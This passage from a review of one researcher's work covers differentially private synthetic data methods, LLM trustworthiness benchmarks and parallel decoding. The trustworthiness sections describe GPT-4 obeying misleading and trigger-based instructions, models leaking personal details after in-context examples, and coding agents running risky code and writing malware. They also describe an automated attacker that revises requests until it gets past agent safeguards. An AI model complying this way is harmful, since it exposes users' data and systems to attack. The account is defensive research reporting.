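*Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Swanberg, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) tested PE on New York taxi records, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator. Without privacy noise, the synthetic records moved steadily closer to the real ones. With noise, PE did worse than two simple baselines. One estimates each column separately and ignores links between columns, and the other adds noise to the answers to the statistical queries of interest. PE did best with a single round, so the noise from further rounds outweighed their gains in accuracy.

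In a second experiment, on census records, the group used Gemini's output as the public data for an existing method called JAM. This beat everything else they tried, but JAM did equally well when they replaced Gemini's output with records drawn uniformly at random, so Gemini had contributed nothing useful.

*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026), on which Lin is third of six authors, responded by removing the language model. Its method, Tab-PE, starts with random values, then adds noise to numbers and occasionally redraws categories, making smaller changes as the rounds go on. Early rounds select candidates at random, weighted by vote count, and later rounds keep the candidates with the most votes.

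Most leading methods for private tables measure how a few columns vary together and build records from those statistics, so they can miss patterns that depend on many columns at once. Tran and colleagues built an extreme test in which the label depends on whether an even or odd number of features are positive, so it can't be predicted without every feature. With five features and an epsilon of 1, every rival did no better than chance, while Tab-PE scored an AUC of 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

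On real data chosen for its complex patterns, the gains were smaller but substantial. Tab-PE reached 49.4 per cent accuracy on a dataset of artificial characters, compared with 40.4 for the best competing method and 80.8 for the private data. It also ran up to 28 times faster than AIM, the leading statistical method. On the simpler datasets that researchers normally use, AIM was about one percentage point better.

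As Tran and colleagues point out, their work does not contradict the earlier study. Swanberg's group found that a language model was bad at generating table rows, and Tab-PE succeeds without one. The choice between Tab-PE and AIM depends mainly on how complex the patterns in the table are, which the data holder may not know in advance.

### Clustering and training by votes

In *PE-means*, Humphries, Lin and Yekhanin (2026) adapted Aug-PE to k-means clustering, which summarises a dataset by $k$ central points. The task suits PE because k-means, like PE, assigns each record to its nearest point. The group developed a separate variant for high-dimensional data.

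Unlike PE, *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), with Lin as third author, trains the language model, using the noisy votes as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model learns to write text that resembles the private records. Unlike in DP-SGD fine-tuning, it never receives those records as input. The group compared the method with Aug-PE on medical abstracts, meeting records, news articles and chatbot conversations.

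Unlike PE, DP-RFT changes the generator, which should help when the original model's training covered too little of the subject. But it needs access to the model's weights, so it can't use closed models, which were a main reason for inventing PE. Each training step that uses the votes also adds to the privacy loss, so more steps require more noise on every vote.

### Why it works, and when it fails

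Lin and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper that PE's output approaches the private data. The proof assumed that every private record appears many times, so that the real votes stand out from the noise. In *Private Evolution Converges* (2025), Gonzalez, Fanti and Ramdas called this assumption unrealistic and showed that the proof fails without it. Without repeated records, matching every record to within a distance $\eta$ in $d$ dimensions requires an epsilon on the order of $d\log(1/\eta)$ when the privacy parameter $\delta$ is zero. For ten dimensions and a distance of 0.1, $d\log(1/\eta)$ is about 23.

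The three proved a different result, for a version of PE that changes only how the algorithm cleans up the noisy counts. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into the other. For $n$ records, the expected error is at most about

$$d\,(n\varepsilon)^{-1/d}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This holds for any dataset, but it is a very weak promise. Halving the error takes roughly $2^d$ times as many records, and embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

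The analysis is more useful for deciding how many rounds to run. Further rounds help when the first candidates are far from the private data, but make them worse when that distance is already smaller than the error caused by noise. This may explain why one round was best for Gemini's taxi records, while image quality kept improving over many rounds.

PE does far better in practice than this bound suggests. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) looked for the reason in the generator. A good image generator rarely produces random pixels, so its outputs occupy a small part of the space of possible images. If they effectively have only $k$ dimensions, and enough of their variation points towards the private data, then $k$ replaces $d$ in the exponent. They estimated an effective dimension of about 15 for typical text generators.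 If that is the right $k$ for the bound, halving the error still takes about 33,000 times as much data. The analysis explains why the choice of generator matters, but it cannot predict how well PE will do on a particular dataset.

McMillan and colleagues also found that PE can lose whole groups of records. Suppose 70 of 100 records lie in one cluster and 30 in another far away, and PE keeps three candidates per round, starting with two in the large cluster and one in the small. Two variations of each give four candidates in the large cluster, with about 17.5 votes each, and two in the small one, with 15 each. Aug-PE keeps the top three, so it loses the small cluster in the first round, even without noise. Random selection only delays the loss. The chance that all three selected candidates come from the same cluster is 37 per cent per round, so both clusters last five rounds only about 10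 per cent of the time. If variations can't cross the gap, a lost cluster never returns. The result resembles mode collapse in a GAN.

Their fix, GAPE, accounts for where the candidates are. It discards candidates with very low counts, then chooses a set that leaves the remaining votes as close as possible to a chosen candidate. In the example, this favours keeping one candidate in the small cluster. The group proved that GAPE finds every cluster if the clusters are large and far apart and PE starts with a candidate near each. On medical abstracts and Reddit conversations, GAPE was about as good as Aug-PE overall and covered more of the real data only when epsilon was large. Random selection had the worst coverage.

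### What the guarantee leaves out

PE protects the records used in the voting. Lin and colleagues state that it does not protect people whose data was already used to train the foundation model. They hold the original data holder or the model's developer responsible for any privacy breach there, and advise users to make sure the private data does not overlap with the training data. For a closed model, that means using only records that nobody has ever posted or shared, such as a hospital's unreleased files. They followed this advice when they tested PE with the image model Stable Diffusion, using two cats whose photographs had never been online.

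This advice is sound for the hospital, but it does not help a patient whose records have already leaked into a training set. Swanberg and colleagues note that researchers hotly dispute whether the data used to train large language models should count as public. The simulators and Tab-PE's simple operators largely avoid this problem.

Lin and colleagues write that Microsoft and Apple have adopted PE. They cite a 2024 Microsoft post that Lin co-wrote on private synthetic data, and a 2025 Apple page on finding aggregate trends for Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. They do not name a Microsoft product that uses PE.

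## What did the studies of trustworthiness and of faster generation find?

The trustworthiness studies found that a more capable model can be easier to mislead, and that coding agents often carry out risky requests. They also showed that a safety score depends strongly on how the prompts are worded and what counts as a failure. Lin was not first author on any of these papers. The work on faster generation found ways for text and image models to produce many parts of an output at once, though doing so may reduce quality.

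### DecodingTrust

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The full test has about 536,000 prompts and cost about $9,000 to run on GPT-4. They also tested several small open models, including Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the eight areas and the overall scores, where 100 is the best possible.

| Area | What the group tested | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (7B) |
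|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Avoiding offensive text | 47.0 | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Stereotype bias | Rejecting stereotypes about 24 groups of people | 87.0 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on text altered to cause mistakes | 56.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Handling unusual styles and very recent events | 73.6 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Resisting misleading examples in the prompt | 81.3 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
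| Privacy | Not revealing personal information | 70.1 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | Recognising immoral actions | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | Similar income predictions across groups | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in only two areas, adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness. According to the paper's text, GPT-4 also did best on adversarial demonstrations, but GPT-3.5 has the higher score there.

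Llama 2's perfect fairness score is less impressive than it looks, because three other small models also scored 100 and a model can treat all groups alike by predicting the same income for everyone. Wang and colleagues warn that a high fairness score can come with weak predictions.

The privacy score combines three tests, one of which checked whether the models had memorised email addresses from their training data. The group used about 3,300 names and addresses from the published emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. Given the text just before an address, GPT-3.5 gave the correct address at most 5.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4 at most 4.0 per cent. Given a person's name and five other people's addresses at the same domain (the part after the @), GPT-4 was right up to 48.2 per cent of the time. When the five examples came from other domains, neither model was right more than 0.6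 per cent of the time.

The group took the correct answers as evidence of memorisation, but some may have been good guesses, because organisations often form email addresses from names in a standard way and five examples can reveal the pattern. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the group could only assume that the data included the Enron emails.

In another test, researchers put personal details, such as phone numbers and passwords, into a conversation and told the model to protect them. When asked for the details, GPT-4 revealed none of the 18 types, while GPT-3.5 revealed several. After being shown three examples of an assistant giving such details away, both models revealed every type.

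In the remaining test, the researchers told the model a secret, such as someone's divorce, and asked whether it could tell another person. They tried 17 ways of marking the news as private. GPT-4 sometimes passed the news on when told "confidentially" but not when told "in confidence". It leaked secrets more often than GPT-3.5, partly because it sometimes treated the question as a request to write the message. When the researchers asked instead whether passing on the news was appropriate, neither model leaked it.

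On these three tests GPT-3.5 scored 83.8, 52.0 and 74.5, and GPT-4 scored 77.3, 72.9 and 48.2. The overall privacy scores are plain averages of these numbers, although the paper's stated method gives the email test slightly more weight. With that weighting, both overall scores rise by about a point and GPT-3.5 stays ahead. GPT-4 scored lower overall even though it was much better at protecting details that a user has typed in.

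### Why GPT-4 was easier to mislead

With ordinary prompts, GPT-4 was usually at least as trustworthy as GPT-3.5. For example, both scored 99 for rejecting stereotypes. When the researchers instructed the models to be biased, GPT-3.5's score fell to 64 and GPT-4's to 40. In the toxicity tests, misleading instructions raised the probability of offensive text from at most 32 per cent to nearly 100 per cent for both models.

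Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 did worse under such prompts because it followed instructions more precisely. In another experiment that supports this, they told the models to give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared in the text. GPT-4 did so every time and was still 95 per cent accurate on the other inputs, whereas GPT-3.5 complied only 35 per cent of the time. The same trait helped GPT-4 when it was told to protect personal details.

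Some of the results measure instruction-following more than understanding. An instruction to accept every action raised the share of immoral actions that GPT-4 labelled acceptable from 4 to 100 per cent, and the share for GPT-3.5 from 6 to 20 per cent. GPT-4 may have been able to identify these actions as immoral but followed the instruction anyway. That would still be a serious fault in a service that relied on GPT-4's moral judgement.

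OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the scores are now of historical interest. Even in 2023, they did not measure finished products. In *DecodingTrust*, a Microsoft Research post for a wider audience, Lin, Boxin Wang and Bo Li wrote that the team had worked with Microsoft's product groups to confirm that the weaknesses did not affect Microsoft's customer-facing services. They attributed this partly to the safeguards that finished applications add around a model. They had also shared the research with OpenAI, which noted the potential weaknesses in its system cards, the documents that describe its models. The post includes no test results for Microsoft's services, so outsiders could not check the claim that they were unaffected.

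### Models that handle images

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, applied the same approach to models that generate images from text or answer questions about images. Lin was 22nd of the 25 authors. The study covered six areas: safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, robustness to adversarial inputs, and robustness to unfamiliar inputs. No model was best in all six.

To assess safety, the group measured how often a model accepted a harmful request and how often its output was actually harmful. The two rates can differ widely, as with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which accepted 73 per cent of the requests but produced harmful images for only 14 per cent. Among the image generators, the rate of harmful output ranged from 12 per cent for Nova Canvas, made by Amazon, which helped fund the study, to 31 per cent for Flux. Among the models that answer questions about images, it ranged from 1 per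 cent for GPT-4V to 62 per cent for LLaVa.

In the hallucination tests, the best image generator was 39.7 per cent accurate and the best image reader 46.9 per cent. The group had picked the examples on which three other models did worst, so the models err far less often than this in normal use.

The privacy results are more worrying. The group collected 1,816 recent street photographs, leaving out landmarks, and asked the models where each was taken. GPT-4o named the right country 98 per cent of the time, the right city 60 per cent and the right ZIP code 27 per cent. The models almost never refused. Differential privacy, the subject of much of Lin's other work, would not prevent this, because it protects training records and here the model works out the location from a new photograph.

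Fairness was again hard to score. Llama 3.2 appeared to be among the fairest models largely because it refused so many questions. It also did extremely badly on a test of whether models sacrifice historical accuracy for fairness.

### Coding agents

Unlike a chatbot, a coding agent can run dangerous code as well as suggest it. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,050 tests in which a user asks an agent to run risky code. The tests cover 25 scenarios, such as deleting an important system file, and present the request as code or in plain English. Each test runs in an isolated container, and a script then checks what the agent did, for example whether the file is still there. This is more reliable than asking another language model to judge the agent's reply.

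The 19 agents in the study often complied. They refused dangerous operations on files and operating systems more often than they refused to run badly written code, and they refused requests written in code more often than the same requests in plain English. Some of the scenarios counted in the overall failure rate involve ordinary programming faults, such as a missing default case, and an agent that runs a faulty program on request would not necessarily help with an attack.

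RedCode also includes 160 requests to write malicious software. GPT-4 refused 11 per cent of them when it worked as an agent, while Claude Opus refused 97 per cent. GPT-3.5's refusals fell from 88 to 31 per cent when it worked as an agent that could test and revise its code. Antivirus software flagged at most 5.6 per cent of any model's output, because few of the programs resembled real malware closely enough.

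*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed requests with an automated attacker. The attacker sends a request, checks the result, revises the request if the attack failed, and saves what worked for later attempts. Against the agent OpenCodeInterpreter, it raised the attack success rate from 55 to 72 per cent for running risky code and from 9 to 59 per cent for writing malicious software. Against Cursor, a commercial coding tool, the rate rose from 63 to 73 per cent.

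Standard methods for getting around a model's safeguards often did worse than plain requests. These methods can get an agent to accept a task, but the agent must then also write working code. RedCodeAgent checks that the agent does both. In 82 of 810 test cases on OpenCodeInterpreter, it succeeded where every other method had failed.

In *BlueCodeAgent*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2025) used similar attacks to build a defence. Their system finds past attacks that resemble a new request, summarises them as rules, and uses the rules to decide whether the request is safe. If it suspects a flaw in code, it also writes a test and runs the code to check whether the flaw is real. Lin was fourth of the six authors.

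The group measured success with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe cases the system catches, $FP$ the number of false alarms, and $FN$ the number of unsafe cases it misses. A perfect system scores 1. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, BlueCodeAgent improved F1 by an average of 14.7 per cent across four tasks. It scored at least 0.98 at spotting biased requests, malicious requests and hidden instructions. Detection was probably easier in these tasks than in real use, because the group generated the unsafe examples with its own attack process and the safe ones were ordinary programming exercises.

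Finding vulnerable code was much harder. BlueCodeAgent raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.64 to 0.68, on a test with 140 vulnerable and 140 safe pieces of code. A system that called every piece vulnerable would score 0.67, and BlueCodeAgent came close to doing that, wrongly flagging 109 of the 140 safe pieces. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 0.77, but Claude scored 0.75 on its own and 0.78 when the group simply showed it similar examples. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude raised the score more than adding BlueCodeAgent to either model did.

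### Do fixed tests stay informative?

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not apply to later models and that developers could train models to do well on the published prompts. They released their tools so that others could test new models, and planned to keep newly generated prompts private.

Guo and colleagues argued in *RedCodeAgent* that fixed safety tests for coding agents can quickly become outdated, because agents learn to block familiar attacks while remaining open to slightly different ones. Their results show that a fixed test can also be misleading from the start. The original requests for malicious software succeeded 9 per cent of the time against OpenCodeInterpreter, which made it look fairly safe, but it looked much less safe once an attacker could adapt.

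*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, described tests such as DecodingTrust as snapshots in time. That is fair, but the review did not measure how quickly the scores become outdated.

RedCodeAgent adapts its methods as it learns, but it still takes its scenarios from fixed collections, so it can find new ways to cause a known harm but not new kinds of harm. Its changing methods also make it harder to compare results from different years. Fixed tests are still useful for comparing models on the same questions and for exposing weaknesses, though a good score on an old public test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

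### Writing the parts of an answer in parallel

A language model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Skeleton-of-Thought* (2023) speeds this up without changing the model, by having it outline the answer and then expand all the points at once.

Suppose an answer has eight points of 50 tokens each. Normally the model needs 400 sequential steps to write it. If it first writes a 40-token outline and then writes all the points in parallel, it needs 40 steps for the outline and about 50 for the points, or 90 in total. The computer still has to produce every token, but parallel writing saves time because a computer writing a single text spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for several texts at once. The time saved is proportionally smaller than the reduction in steps, because each parallel step takes somewhat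 longer and the answer isn't complete until the longest point is finished.

Xuefei Ning and Lin wrote a Microsoft Research post about the method, claiming in the title that it "speeds up and improves LLM output". An outline may well improve an answer made up of separate points, such as advice on preparing for an interview. It works poorly for a calculation, because the model would have to write the fourth step without seeing the result of the third. The method therefore includes a router, which decides whether a question should get an outline or an ordinary answer.

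### Generating an image in one step

Autoregressive image models face the same delay. They represent an image as a series of tokens and choose each one in light of those before it:

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token. If the model produces one token per pass, an image with a 16-by-16 grid of tokens takes 256 passes. Choosing all the tokens independently would take only one, but the parts of the image would no longer match. For example, if the two halves of a picture are always both red or both blue, with equal probability, independent choices would give mismatched halves half the time.

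*Distilled Decoding 1* (2024) solves this by making all the random choices in advance. Flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into data, makes each token depend in a fixed way on a piece of noise and the earlier tokens. The same noise then always produces the same image. A new network is trained on many pairs of noise and image until it can turn the noise into the image in a single pass. It receives all the noise at once, so it can make the two halves of the picture consistent.

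*Distilled Decoding 2* (2025) uses the original model to estimate how to change each token to make it more probable, given the tokens before it. Another network makes the same estimate for the new generator's own output, and the difference between the two estimates shows how to correct the generator. The generator no longer has to copy a fixed pairing of noise and image, so it can learn its own mapping from one to the other.

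Both methods generate images faster but with some loss of quality, measured by FID. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in passes because producing a whole image in one pass takes more work than producing a single token.

### Lin's public statements on AI safety

Lin's public statements on safety, made jointly with colleagues, are mainly about testing and protecting existing systems. In the Microsoft Research post on DecodingTrust, Lin, Wang and Li called their assessment "only a starting point" and hoped that other researchers would build on it and find weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. Lin also co-wrote Microsoft's posts on RedCodeAgent and BlueCodeAgent. None of the posts Microsoft Research lists for Lin has a title about long-term AI risk or governance.
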